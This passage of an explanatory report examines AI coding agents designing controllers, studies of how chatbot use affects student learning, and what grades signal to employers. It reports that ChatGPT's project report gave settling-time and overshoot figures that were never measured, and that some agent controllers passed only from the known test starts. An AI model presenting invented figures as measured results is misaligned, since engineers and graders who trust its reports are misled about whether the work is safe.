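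The agents passed in 215 of 330 sessions. On the simpler machines they nearly always did. They swung up and balanced a pendulum, or a similar device on a cart, in 12 of 12 sessions, and one standard design for a line of 20 vehicles with delayed, noisy sensors passed in 47 of 53. The humanoid was much harder:

| Task for the simulated humanoid | Sessions passed |
|---|---|
| Walk 3 meters | 5 of 9 |
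| Walk 3 meters under four changed conditions | 6 of 9 |
| Cover 15 meters fast, with a high performance score | 3 of 9 |
| Cover 8 meters with a high score, under five changed conditions | 2 of 9 |
| Walk 3 meters under 100-newton pushes | 0 of 9 |

The changed conditions include a heavier body, a slippery floor and weaker motors. A "high score" is at least 90 percent of the score that a controller trained by reinforcement learning reached after 1.8 million steps of trial and error. With so few sessions per task, a difference such as 5 versus 6 is not meaningful.

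AE 353's gyroscope platform and drone are probably closer in difficulty to the machines the agents handled well than to the humanoid. In 2024, ChatGPT's project code tended to fail when separate parts had to work together. An agent that can run the simulator and fix what breaks has a big advantage with such problems. In a typical passing session in ControlHarbor, the agent wrote and ran 23 programs. So a current agent would probably earn much better marks for the code.

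The reports seem to have carried about 80 percent of the project marks, and ControlHarbor doesn't grade any writing. For the gyroscope report, students mainly had to find out where their own controllers fail, and the agents' record on this is mixed. All three humanoid controllers that passed the fast task failed when the researchers made the motors 20 percent weaker. Wei and colleagues conclude that the agents produced robust designs only when asked to. In 42 of the 115 failed sessions, the controller reached the pass mark on the agent's last run from the five known starts but missed it from the hidden ones. The gyroscope assignment includes a warning against relying on a few good runs in this way.

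Some of these failures may come from the one-hour limit, since AE 353 students have at least two weeks for a project. When agents started from a controller that had already passed an easier humanoid task, they passed the next level in 14 of 17 sessions, compared with 6 of 19 when they started from a blank file. Wei and colleagues note that coding agents also solve a growing share of the tasks in general software benchmarks. However, all three models came from one company. No human engineers attempted the tasks, so the study doesn't show whether a good third-year student would have done better in an hour, though most probably would not have gotten a humanoid to walk.

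### Checking a design claim

ChatGPT's gyroscope report gave a settling time of 2.3 seconds that nobody had measured. A simpler system shows how an engineer can check such a claim. Suppose a small spacecraft moves along a line, with position error p and velocity v, and a thruster sets its acceleration u:

dp/dt = v, dv/dt = u

Engineers call this a double integrator. According to a report, a linear quadratic regulator brings the spacecraft to rest in 2.3 seconds with a weight of 1 on squared position error, 0 on squared velocity and 1 on squared thrust.

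The regulator has the form u = −k₁p − k₂v. To find the two gains, write the lowest possible future cost from any state as ap² + 2bpv + cv². For this system, the conditions for the best controller are

b² = 1, a = bc, c² = 2b

The cost has to be positive, so b = 1 and c = √2. The gains are k₁ = b = 1 and k₂ = c = √2, or about 1.41. Putting them back into the equations of motion gives

p″ + √2 p′ + p = 0

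Textbooks write this kind of equation as p″ + 2ζωp′ + ω²p = 0, where ω sets the speed of the response and ζ the damping. Here ω = 1 and ζ = 1/√2, or about 0.71. Two standard formulas then give

overshoot = e^(−πζ/√(1 − ζ²)) = e^(−π) ≈ 4.3 percent

settling time ≈ 4/(ζω) ≈ 5.7 seconds

The second formula is a rule of thumb for staying within 2 percent of the target, and solving the equation exactly gives 6.0 seconds. The claim is false because the spacecraft still has more than 18 percent of its original error after 2.3 seconds, and settling takes 2.9 seconds even by a looser 5 percent standard.

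The claim is also very plausible. With a weight of about 37 on position instead of 1, the same method would give a settling time of about 2.3 seconds, but the thruster would have to push six times as hard at the start. ChatGPT's other invented number, an overshoot of at most 4.2 percent, is close to the 4.3 percent of this textbook design. The gyroscope platform has different equations, so this doesn't prove that ChatGPT's numbers were wrong for it. But a reader can't use a number's plausibility to tell whether it was measured or invented.

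### Why a pass mark is not a safety standard

A grader who found the false settling time might take off a few points and give credit for the correct gains. That is sensible in a course, which is meant to judge how much a student knows. But an engineer who relied on the false figure of 2.3 seconds to time a docking maneuver could lose the spacecraft.

Errors also add up differently in a design than in an exam. A student with a 90 percent chance of getting each exam question right has an expected score of 90 percent. But if a design depends on ten steps, each with an independent 90 percent chance of being right, all ten will be right only 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). Reviews and tests catch many mistakes, including those of human engineers, but someone has to do them.

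Even a perfect test result can be weak evidence of safety. Wei and colleagues calculate that if a controller succeeds in all of n independent trials, its failure rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n), with 95 percent confidence. This upper limit is 45 percent for five trials and 7.2 percent for 40. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show it. By the same formula, showing that a controller fails at most once in a thousand uses would take about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it fails at most once in a million would take about 3 million.

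A simulator can run a simple controller that many times. For some of the simpler machines, a mathematical proof can also replace much of the testing, and the agents in ControlHarbor often chose designs that come with one. But both the proofs and the trials apply to the engineer's model of the machine. ControlHarbor did not require a proof or include any test on real hardware, where a motor may be 20 percent weaker than in the model.

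## Do students who hand their coursework to a model still learn?

The Illinois study did not measure how much any student learned from relying on ChatGPT. Levey Larson writes of students who pass this way, "They haven't learned much," inferring this from the fact that they did none of the work. The inference is natural and fits the sharp drop in marks at Brown between a take-home midterm and an in-person final. But a student who reads ChatGPT's solutions carefully might learn a fair amount, as students do from worked examples in a textbook. Finding out would require comparing similar students who did their coursework with and without a model, then testing them all without one.

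### What a finished answer removes

Suppose a student has to find the smallest whole number k that steadies the aircraft in dx/dt = 2x + u, where u = −kx. The student might think any push toward the target is enough and answer 1. PrairieLearn marks this wrong. The student then puts k = 1 into the equation, gets dx/dt = x, and sees that the error still grows, so the correction has to outpace the growth. When a similar question appears a week later, the student has to remember that idea and apply it.

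Practice, effortful recall and correcting errors all help to build skill. A student who pastes the question into ChatGPT and gets the answer does none of them. The explanation that comes with the answer is usually easy to follow, and following an explanation feels a lot like being able to produce it. MIT (2026) warns in its committee's report on AI in teaching that a right answer from a chatbot can create an "illusion of learning."

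Psychologists distinguish performance (what people can do at the moment with whatever help they have) from learning (a lasting change in what they can do). According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), in controlled experiments AI repeatedly raises performance on a task while later ability without AI stays flat or falls. The homework mark in AE 353 measures performance, so a midterm without a chatbot comes closer to measuring learning.

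### Practice with a model, then a test without one

The best-known experiment took place in a large high school in Turkey in fall 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 students in about fifty mathematics classrooms. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes four 90-minute sessions with students in grades 9 to 11. Some practiced without AI, some had a plain chatbot running on GPT-4, and some had a version that used guidance from teachers and gave hints but not answers. Afterward everyone took a test without AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results:

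| Group | Practice problems solved, compared with no AI | Test score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Hint-giving tutor | 127% more | No different |

These are relative differences. If the students without AI had solved 10 practice problems and scored 60 on the test, the students with the plain chatbot would have solved about 15 and scored about 50, and the tutor group would have solved about 23 and scored about 60. A teacher who had seen only the practice marks would have thought both AI groups were well ahead.

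Bastani and colleagues think the students used the plain chatbot as a crutch. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI, including high achievers, overestimated how much they had learned. The tutor that gave hints prevented most of the harm to learning but brought no measurable benefit, even though students got through more than twice as many problems with it.

If the same 17 percent loss applied to AE 353, an average student's exam score would fall from 84.81 to about 70. With ChatGPT's 2024 marks on the homework and projects, the student would finish with about 73, a C. This is only an illustration, since four sessions of school mathematics differ greatly from a semester of control theory, but it shows that a student could learn much less and still pass easily.

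Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, looked for the same effect over about 15 minutes. They recruited adults online and gave them fraction problems such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solutions, for the first 12 problems. The researchers removed it without warning for the last three, of which the AI group solved 57 percent and the control group 74 percent.

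Much of that gap may be an artifact of how Liu and colleagues excluded participants. They removed people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could get past this rule by asking GPT-5. The rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the AI group kept more of its weak members. The researchers pointed this out themselves and repeated the experiment with 667 new people, this time excluding people based on a short test given before the AI appeared. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, with 71 percent for the AI group and 77 percent for the control group.

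Six points is still a noticeable loss after a quarter of an hour. In the first experiment, people who had used AI also skipped more of the final problems (20 percent against 11), which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that they gave up sooner. In the second experiment, the difference was smaller (10 percent against 7) and could have been due to chance. Participants had no exam to prepare for and knew that wrong answers carried no penalty, so students with a midterm coming up have better reasons to pay attention.

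### Programmers learning a new tool

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran an experiment closer to engineering work. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes for two short coding tasks, and half had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

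The AI group scored about 50 percent. A summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the other group's score as 67 percent in the text but about 65 in the chart. The chart seems to be right, because the paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points. Either way the difference is large, at about 0.7 standard deviations. The group without AI learned more even though four of its 26 members ran out of time on the second task, which everyone with AI finished.

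The gap was widest on debugging questions. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned to debug. The group without AI also reported having learned more, which was correct in this experiment.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
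|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then let it take over | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix their errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it until they understood | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

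Weighted by group size, the first three patterns average about 33 percent and the last three about 69 percent. So the half of the AI users who kept thinking about the problem did about as well as people with no AI, and nearly all of the loss came from the other half. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, almost the same as the control group.

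The way people use a model may determine what they learn, but the experiment can't establish this, because the groups are tiny and nobody was assigned to a pattern of use. Programmers who already half understood Trio may have found it easier to ask good questions. Access to the assistant was randomly assigned, so the experiment does show that access lowered scores on average. We can't infer from this that the person who pasted in the code would have scored 86 percent by asking follow-up questions.

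People may also ask for more help when it is easier to get. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without help, then with help on request, and then without help again. They made more requests when asking was easier, and those who asked for help did worse in the final round. Asking an agent takes almost no effort. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more damage than chatbots, because writing a question at least makes the user think about the problem.

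### What students do with their own homework

In all these experiments, researchers gave people the model. Rismanchian and colleagues studied what students on the mathematics practice site ALEKS did when they could choose whether to use one. Their study covers 3.2 million interactions by US students from fifth grade to college, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Walker, Fesler and colleagues summarize it in their November 2026 review of the evidence on AI in education for Stanford University.

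Students can easily paste the site's text-only problems into a chatbot, but problems that need a graph used to be much harder to enter. After ChatGPT came out, older students working unsupervised spent less time on the text problems than on the graph problems. On later supervised questions, their odds of answering text problems correctly fell by about 25 percent relative to graph problems. For a student with an 80 percent chance of being right, that chance would fall to 75 percent.

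This is good evidence because a general decline in students' preparation, such as after the pandemic, should have lowered scores on both kinds of problem. Rismanchian and colleagues could not see who used ChatGPT, so the 25 percent is an average over users and non-users, and the effect on heavy users was presumably larger. AE 353 uses a similar site for its homework, much of which is also text that students can paste into a model.

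The Stanford reviewers also describe an experiment by Barcaui, which had the longest delay before a test. In it, 85 business undergraduates in Brazil prepared a presentation about AI using either ChatGPT or ordinary study resources. The ChatGPT group reported spending 3.2 hours on the presentation, and the other group 5.8 hours. The ChatGPT group scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later. The shorter study time alone could explain this result. But students hand work to a model mostly to save time, so in coursework, using a model and studying less usually go together.

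People who are already highly skilled may be less at risk. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower skill growth among ordinary users, but not among those who had made the rosters of elite competitions. The elite users may be better at learning from AI. The study favors another explanation, that competitions that ban AI may admit only people who kept practicing. The data are correlational, and programmers may turn to AI because their progress has stalled.

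### Using a model to study

The results look different when students have to learn something but have nothing to hand in. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a trial at Texas A&M University with 179 students, most of them in engineering. For three days, participants had to spend at least three hours a day studying how language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use textbooks, videos, other students and anything else except a language model. On average, the ChatGPT group did better on the final exam.

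Skill at prompting a model and checking its output predicted which students benefited, while grade point average and prior knowledge did not. Students with little of this skill gained little or even did worse. A list of the main concepts in a sensible order helped novices somewhat.

Although the participants were engineering students, the trial provides little evidence about the student in the Illinois scenario. They had no assignment that ChatGPT could complete for them, and the minimum study time kept them from using it to study for fewer hours. The subject may also have favored the ChatGPT group, since a few pretest questions were about things any chatbot user might notice, such as hallucinations. If the final exam had similar questions, spending nine hours with ChatGPT would itself have been useful practice.

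In an experiment by Contractor and Reyes, also in the Stanford review, 211 US undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar technical topic and wrote an essay on it. Those with AI knew more about the topic both immediately and a week later. But students who had mainly used AI to draft the essay lost their writing advantage when they later wrote an essay without help.

The most encouraging result comes from *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026). The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes in applied subjects such as statistics, optimization and simulation. Instructors designed AI tools for their own classes, including coaches that asked questions, tutors for exam practice, and simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers randomly chose which classes would use the tools right away and which would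 wait a term.

Li and colleagues measured learning with exams that barred AI, mostly on paper and under supervision. They compared how much scores changed in classes with AI and in classes still waiting for it. If the average rose from 75 to 79 in a class with AI and from 75 to 76 in a waiting class, the estimated benefit would be 3 points. Across the trial, the estimated benefit was 0.32 standard deviations when the researchers analyzed individual students and 0.26 when they analyzed whole classes. A gain of 0.32 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. However, the true effect could plausibly be as small as 0.06 or as large as 0.59.

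Li and colleagues write that their estimates contradict the negative results of earlier studies, but the conflict is smaller than that suggests because the treatments were so different. Most of their instructors had students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before seeing an answer, whereas the plain chatbot in Turkey gave the answer to anyone who asked. Students in the waiting classes could presumably still use ordinary chatbots on their own, so the trial tests the value of adding a well-designed tool, not of AI compared with none. Some of the benefit may also have come from the extra thought instructors put into their courses. Even so, a gain of 0.3 standard deviations on a supervised exam is substantial, and it is strong evidence against the view that AI in a course must damage learning.

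### Adding up the studies

Walker, Fesler and colleagues reviewed 1,686 papers and found 52 that met their standard for strong causal evidence. This ratio makes the field look worse than it is, because many of the other papers are descriptive and were not designed to test an effect. Of the 868 papers added since their previous review, 201 were experiments or close substitutes, and 32 of those met the standard. Forty-two of the 52 studies concern tools for students.

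The reviewers distinguish using AI to produce work from using it to support learning. They conclude that support is more likely to help, "although neither type of use consistently improves learning." The mixed results come mainly from studies of AI used for support. In one semester-long study, 155 students in a discrete mathematics course had an AI tutor that commented on their proofs. Their homework improved significantly, but their scores on exams without AI did not. In a trial with almost 7,000 middle school students, an AI tutor slowed practice and brought no overall gain.

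Advice on designing these tools is also less settled than the experiment in Turkey suggests. In a study by Cao and colleagues with 199 US college students, those who immediately got the correct answer and an explanation later scored higher than those whose chatbot began with encouragement and hints. So a tool that withholds answers is not necessarily better for learning. Seeing the answer may do little harm if the student has already tried the problem and then reads the explanation.

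The evidence on having a model produce the work is more one-sided. Besides the studies of ALEKS, the Brazilian presentations and the essays, the reviewers cite an experiment with 24 programming students in Canada. Beginners who had ChatGPT write complete solutions did well on the task but understood little of the code. None of these four studies found that students learned more by having a model do the work. Four is a small number, the studies measure different things, and in two of them the key comparison was between students who had chosen how to use AI. Still, their results all agree with those of the larger experiments, and together they make Levey Larson's inference about the Illinois scenario likely to be right.

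Little is known about how long the damage or the benefit lasts. Apart from the Brazilian test after 45 days, most follow-ups in the review came after a week or less. The reviewers relied heavily on preprints, and they may have missed relevant studies because they used a language model for the first round of screening. Li and colleagues' trial came out too late for them to include.

### Calculators and freed time

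Ornik is more hopeful about what students can gain. He told Levey Larson that ChatGPT, "like calculators in math classes," is here to stay. He expects students to keep using it for the simpler mathematics, and plans to add more open-ended questions to bring them to "a higher level of critical thinking." Edutopia's *Powerful Studies to Read on Artificial Intelligence* makes a similar comparison, noting that calculators didn't destroy mathematics.

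There are good arguments for letting students hand routine coursework to a model. Engineers already leave most routine calculation to software, including the controller gains for a drone with twelve state variables. If ChatGPT can save a student most of the 31 hours that the AE 353 homework might take, the student could spend that time finding out where a controller fails and why. That work is closer to what employers need than calculating a matrix exponential on paper.

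A calculator does one step of a problem, and the student still has to decide what to calculate. A language model can do the whole problem, including the setup, which carried most of the marks on the thermodynamics exam that o3 did so well on.

The argument also depends on students spending the saved time on something harder. Barcaui's ChatGPT group saved 2.6 hours and remembered less, but nobody had given them harder work for that time. A study of Python learners in Germany and the Netherlands by Lehmann and colleagues is a better test. According to the Stanford review, the students with ChatGPT covered more topics but understood them less well, so there was no overall effect on learning. The gap between students who started with little knowledge and the rest also widened.

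Judgment may depend on the routine skills too. Only someone who has calculated a few settling times would easily catch the false claim that a spacecraft would settle in 2.3 seconds. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people with AI fell furthest behind on debugging, the skill they would need to check a model's code.

Some of the evidence does favor Ornik. The highest quiz scores went to the two programmers who let the assistant write the code and then asked it questions until they understood. In Li and colleagues' trial, several instructors used AI for simulations and role-play that let students practice applying what they had learned, and exam scores rose. But two people are too few to support a teaching policy, and the trial was too small to show which of the tools helped.

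Ornik's plan also depends on students doing the open-ended work themselves. In fall 2024 they had good reason to, because ChatGPT did badly on the projects. Coding agents have since become much better at designing controllers, so students can now hand over much of that work too.

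## What does a passing grade tell an employer or a licensing body?

An employer who sees a B in control systems on a transcript usually doesn't know how much the homework counted, whether anyone watched the exams, or how much of the work a language model did. The employer has to infer the graduate's ability from the letter alone. Economists have two main explanations of why this can work, and language models create problems for both.

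### Two reasons to hire the graduate with the B

The simpler explanation is that the course taught the student something useful. In what economists call the human capital view, education makes people more productive, and the grade certifies roughly how much they gained.

Michael Spence gave the other explanation in a 1973 paper, *Job Market Signaling*. A credential can be informative even if the course teaches nothing, as long as able people can earn it with less effort or money than others. Suppose employers pay $10,000 more to graduates with a B in a hard course. A strong student would need at least $6,000 to make the effort worthwhile, and a weak student would need $15,000. The strong student takes the course and comes out $4,000 ahead, while the weak student stays away to avoid losing $5,000. Employers are then right to pay extra, because only strong students have the B.

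If both students can use a model to do the work with $1,000 worth of effort, both get the B and come out $9,000 ahead. Employers who notice will stop paying the premium. The instructor can't fix this by assigning harder homework if the model can do it with just as little effort from students. In fall 2024, the projects in AE 353 still preserved some of the difference in effort between the two students, because ChatGPT's projects scored 16 points below the class average.

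On the human capital view, the problem is that the B certifies a skill the graduate probably doesn't have. Most of the experiments that gave students finished answers suggest that students who let a model do their practice don't gain the skill.

Real courses presumably both sort people and teach them, but the right remedy depends on which they mainly do. If they mainly sort people, a supervised exam fixes most of the problem, and the hours students save on homework are a benefit. If they mainly teach, the exam can reveal that a skill is missing, but the graduate still lacks it.

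### How much a pass should change an employer's mind

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a student who passed has mastered the material. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 70 percent of students have mastered it and pass with probability 0.95, while the other 30 percent pass with probability 0.30. Out of 1,000 students, 755 pass, of whom 665 have mastered the material and 90 have not. An employer who knows only that a student passed should be 88 percent confident that the student has mastered it, compared with 70 percent before seeing the grade.

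Now suppose that some of the students who haven't mastered the material use a model, which raises their chance of passing to 0.95.

| Share of the 300 weaker students who use a model | Passes with mastery | Passes without mastery | Confidence in mastery after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 665 | 90 | 88% |
| Half | 665 | 188 | 78% |
| All | 665 | 285 | 70% |

In the last row, everyone has the same chance of passing, so neither a passing nor a failing grade gives any information about mastery. The share of failing students who have mastered the material rises from 14 percent without models to 70 percent if all the weaker students use one.

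If m is the share of weaker students who use a model, the employer's confidence after a pass is

0.665 / (0.665 + 0.30 × (0.30 + 0.65m))

This calculation holds the share of students who master the material at 70 percent, which fits the signaling view. If reliance on models also lowers that share to 60 percent, and half of the remaining students use a model, an employer can be about 70 percent confident that a student who passed has mastered the material, down from 78 percent.

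The example is too pessimistic for a course like AE 353, where a student who depends on a language model would still need about 45 percent on the exams to pass. It better fits an online course without supervised exams.

### How many students use a model this way

The largest source on this is the survey of more than 95,000 US students, published in *Science* in May 2026. Igor Chirikov of UC Berkeley led the research with colleagues at Cornell University and the University of Technology Sydney, although Greenwood attributes it to Cornell.

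The students answered in spring 2024, so the results were already two years old. Chirikov told Kapoor, who interviewed him for UC Berkeley, that the survey feels like it's "from a past life already." About two thirds of the students used generative AI. Kapoor reports that 9 percent of those users cheated, which would be about 6 percent of all students, while Greenwood reports that 9 percent of all students did. The figure was 26 percent among daily users and 7 percent among monthly users. The researchers asked about cheating indirectly to encourage honest answers, but students still had to recognize that their use broke the rules, so Chirikov considers the numbers conservative.

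Newer surveys show much more use but provide less evidence about cheating. *Students still think they write better than GenAI, but not equally* (Henricksen and Gallagher, 2026) found that 84 percent of students at an unnamed US university reported using generative AI at least weekly in spring 2026. In a December 2025 UK survey of 1,054 undergraduates, described in The Decoder's *95% of UK students now use AI*, 25 percent said they generated text for assessed work and edited it before submitting. In California State University's *Ahead of the Curve*, a fall 2025 survey across 22 campuses, 80 percent of student respondents said they won't submit AI-generated work as their own.

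Suppose the other 20 percent do submit such work. If they are spread evenly across the invented class, m is 0.2 and a pass leaves the employer 84 percent confident. If they all belong to the group that hasn't mastered the material, m is about 0.67 and that confidence drops to 75 percent. The true figure is probably somewhere in between. Weaker students have more to gain, but Chirikov notes that bright students at selective universities also feel pressure to get a perfect GPA. On these assumptions a pass is still informative, but noticeably less than it would be without models, when the employer could be 88 percent confident.

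### The same students with and without supervision

An individual grade can differ greatly between a take-home exam and an in-person one. In Serrano's class at Brown, the average fell from 96 on the take-home midterm to about 48 on the in-person final. The midterm's median was 98, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams* (2026).

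Of the 27 students who didn't take the final, 18 had dropped the course and nine didn't come, according to TechSpot's *Professor's chart exposes the scale of AI cheating in college exams*. The 27 included 22 of the 40 students with perfect midterm scores (55 percent), but only five of the other 46 (11 percent). Students with perfect scores would normally be the least likely to leave.

Most of the students who stayed in the class scored more than 30 points lower on the final than on the midterm, and three scored zero. TechSpot highlights two students whose marks barely changed. One went from 95.5 to 95. The other had the lowest midterm score in the class, 55, so an employer who ranked the class by midterm marks would have put this student last. The same student scored 59 on the final, which was above average.

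TechSpot goes too far in inferring that these two were probably the only ones who took the midterm without AI. The midterm had no time limit and the final lasted three hours, so honest students could easily have scored 20 or 30 points lower on the final. Some may also have found it hard to take an exam in a classroom after the December 2025 shooting at Brown, which was why Serrano had offered a take-home midterm. A proof-based economics exam is also quite different from an engineering course with projects.

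The low average on the final may partly reflect who enrolled, and not only what they failed to learn. The class usually has about 30 students, and Svrluga reports that Serrano wonders whether the promise of take-home exams attracted the additional students. Spence's theory predicts something like this, since a credential that becomes easier to earn attracts people who would otherwise have stayed away.

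Serrano discarded the midterm, made the final worth 80 percent of the grade, and lowered the pass mark from 50 to 40. A pass that term therefore depended mostly on supervised work but required a lower score than usual, and an employer wouldn't know either fact from reading a transcript. Serrano told Gioino that employers will eventually notice if Brown keeps graduating people who haven't learned the material.

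### Grades across whole universities

If the same thing were happening everywhere, grades should have risen most in courses where a model can do the work. Two large 2026 studies of this question reached different conclusions.

Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, analyzed about 507,000 grades from 319 courses at a selective public university in Texas between 2018 and 2025. For each course, he used the fall 2022 syllabus, published before ChatGPT's release, to calculate the share of required tasks that involved writing or coding. He then compared how grades changed in courses with many such tasks and in courses with few. The share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points, from a baseline of 44 percent.

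That figure compares a course made up entirely of writing and coding with a course that has none. In the average course, these tasks were 24 percent of the total, which implies an increase of about 3 points. The effect was much larger in courses where homework counted for more than 30 percent of the grade, and in the others it was small and could have been zero. This is good evidence that students were handing in a model's work, because better learning should have raised exam marks too.

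As a further check, Chirikov tested whether oral presentations, where AI helps less, predicted higher grades. The test found no significant relationship, but the estimate (6 points, with a standard error of 9) was too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for writing and coding. The estimate for coding alone was even less precise because only about 7 percent of the courses had coding tasks. The study therefore provides little evidence about engineering courses like AE 353.

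Chirikov's paper finds that A-minus and B-plus grades turned into A's, with no clear change in C's, D's or F's, and it has no data on individual students. It therefore doesn't show what he is quoted as saying in Axios' *The ChatGPT era prompts a boom in A-graded coursework* (2026): "We have a C student who is now an A student."

Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, studied 1,391 courses at a public university in the Midwest. They measured the share of each course's grade that came from work students could do unsupervised with a language model. After ChatGPT's release, grades in courses made up entirely of such work rose by only 0.01 to 0.07 points more, on a 4-point scale, than grades in courses with none. The estimate within that range depends on whether the pandemic's effects on grading had faded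 by 2023. The researchers can rule out a relative increase above 0.11 points, which is less than half the 0.3-point difference between a B-minus and a B.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Chirikov's estimate for GPA is 0.12, but it is uncertain enough to be compatible with the Midwestern results. The Midwestern study may also underestimate the effect, because it counts any open-notes exam as work a model could do. AE 353 would count as fully exposed by this definition, although half of its grade comes from exams where students normally can't use a chatbot. The sample also leaves out computer science.

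An instructor who grades on a curve can keep the average constant even as less skilled students move up, so stable averages don't prove that grades still measure skill. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues checked for this using college admission test scores. Before the pandemic, a student who scored 100 points higher on the SAT than a classmate earned about 0.21 more grade points. After ChatGPT's release, this relationship didn't weaken detectably more in exposed courses than in others, and they can rule out a relative drop of more than about a sixth.

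The relationship between SAT scores and grades is decent evidence that grades still sort students by the ability they arrived with, which is what matters on the signaling view. It is almost no evidence about human capital, meaning the knowledge and skills students gained from the course. If students with high SAT scores let a model do all their homework and still got the best grades, the relationship would look the same even though nobody had learned the material.

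Even without AI, a passing grade is weak evidence of mastery when few students fail. Fewer than 1 percent of grades at the Midwestern university were failing. If 70 percent of students there had mastered their material, and every student who failed had not, a pass would raise an employer's confidence that a student had mastered it only from 70 to 71 percent. In the invented class, about a quarter of students fail when nobody uses a model. When nearly everyone passes, employers have to look at the difference between a B and an A, which is where the inflation in Texas occurred.

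### What employers use instead

American employers were already relying less on grades before ChatGPT existed. In surveys of companies that hire graduates by the National Association of Colleges and Employers (NACE), 73 percent screened candidates by GPA in 2019. The share fell to a low of 37 percent by 2023, according to NACE's *Nearly Two-Thirds of Employers Use Skills-based Hiring Practices for New Entry-level Hires*, then rose to 46 percent in the *Job Outlook 2025* survey. The newest figure, in NACE's *Employer Use of Skills-Based Hiring Practices Grows*, is 42 percent.

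ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so it can't explain most of the fall. The later changes are small enough to be due to chance. NACE's *Skills-based hiring grows, but college students don't fully understand it* reports that the newest survey had only 183 respondents and took place in August and September 2025. The survey therefore doesn't show how employers reacted to the agents and the Brown case of 2026.

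Employers who no longer screen by GPA still rely on universities. They say they look first at a candidate's major, and then at demonstrated skills. An aerospace engineering degree requires passing courses like AE 353, so the passes still matter even when nobody checks the marks. In the newest survey, 70 percent of employers said they used skills-based hiring, most often in interviews. Interviews may also be getting more demanding. Nadvornick (2026), in *AI is changing how employers evaluate job applicants*, reports that some businesses no longer trust application materials and ask applicants to do more during hiring.

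In Spence's terms, these employers are looking for a signal that applicants can't easily produce with a model. An interviewer can ask an applicant to explain at a whiteboard why k has to be greater than 2. This takes five minutes, and an applicant who let ChatGPT do the course will have trouble with it. But an employer can do this only with the people it interviews, and it may already have used grades or degrees to choose them.

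### Accreditation and the licensing exam

Engineering has two outside checks that most subjects lack. In the United States, ABET accredits degree programs, and state boards license individual engineers.

ABET reviews whether a program teaches what it should, has qualified faculty and adequate laboratories, and includes a major design project. It also requires programs to assess whether students can do things such as design a system, run an experiment and communicate the results. This gives an employer some assurance that a B comes from a serious course. But ABET doesn't test or certify individual graduates, so someone who relied on a model throughout has the same accredited degree as everyone else. Programs also assess students' abilities largely from their coursework, so if models wrote the project reports, a program could appear to be meeting its goals when it wasn't.

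The Fundamentals of Engineering exam does test individuals. Candidates usually take it in a supervised test center near the end of their degree. It has 110 questions and lasts more than five hours. Candidates get an electronic reference handbook and may bring only approved calculator models. The calculator rule has become more important because, Svrluga reports, companies now sell ordinary-looking calculators with a camera and generative AI inside. To become a licensed professional engineer, a graduate must normally also gain about four years of experience and pass a second exam.

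A supervised exam can restore much of the information that coursework has lost. In the invented class from earlier, where every weaker student used a model, a pass left the employer 70 percent confident that a graduate had mastered the material. If graduates who have mastered it pass the licensing exam with probability 0.90 and the rest with probability 0.30, a pass on both the course and the exam raises that confidence to 0.63/(0.63 + 0.09), or 88 percent, the same level the course grade alone provided before anyone used a model.

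For a control engineer, though, the exam leaves a lot untested. It covers a whole degree, so only a small part of it concerns control. Correct answers in other subjects can make up for wrong ones, so a candidate could miss every control question and still pass. The questions have fixed answers, like the parts of AE 353 on which ChatGPT did best, and candidates don't have to design a controller or defend it in a report. The years of experience are a better check on judgment, because other engineers see the candidate's work and have to vouch for it.

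Many engineers also never take the exam. Licensing is standard for people who sign off on public works such as bridges, but most states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers, including aerospace companies. A student who passes AE 353 and goes to work on aircraft controls may therefore never take an outside test of what the course taught.

### Skill with AI as something to certify

Some employers would rather know what a graduate can do with a model than without one, contrary to what this section has assumed so far. According to NACE's *More than two out of five of college class of 2026*, employers want new hires who can write effective prompts, check a model's output, and judge when to use AI. Chirikov and his coauthors warn that banning AI in courses may hurt students who apply to employers who expect experience with it.

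If a graduate will design controllers with a coding agent, a project mark earned with one may predict job performance better than a paper exam does. Engineering courses already let students use simulators and other software for most heavy calculation, and few people think this makes the grades dishonest.

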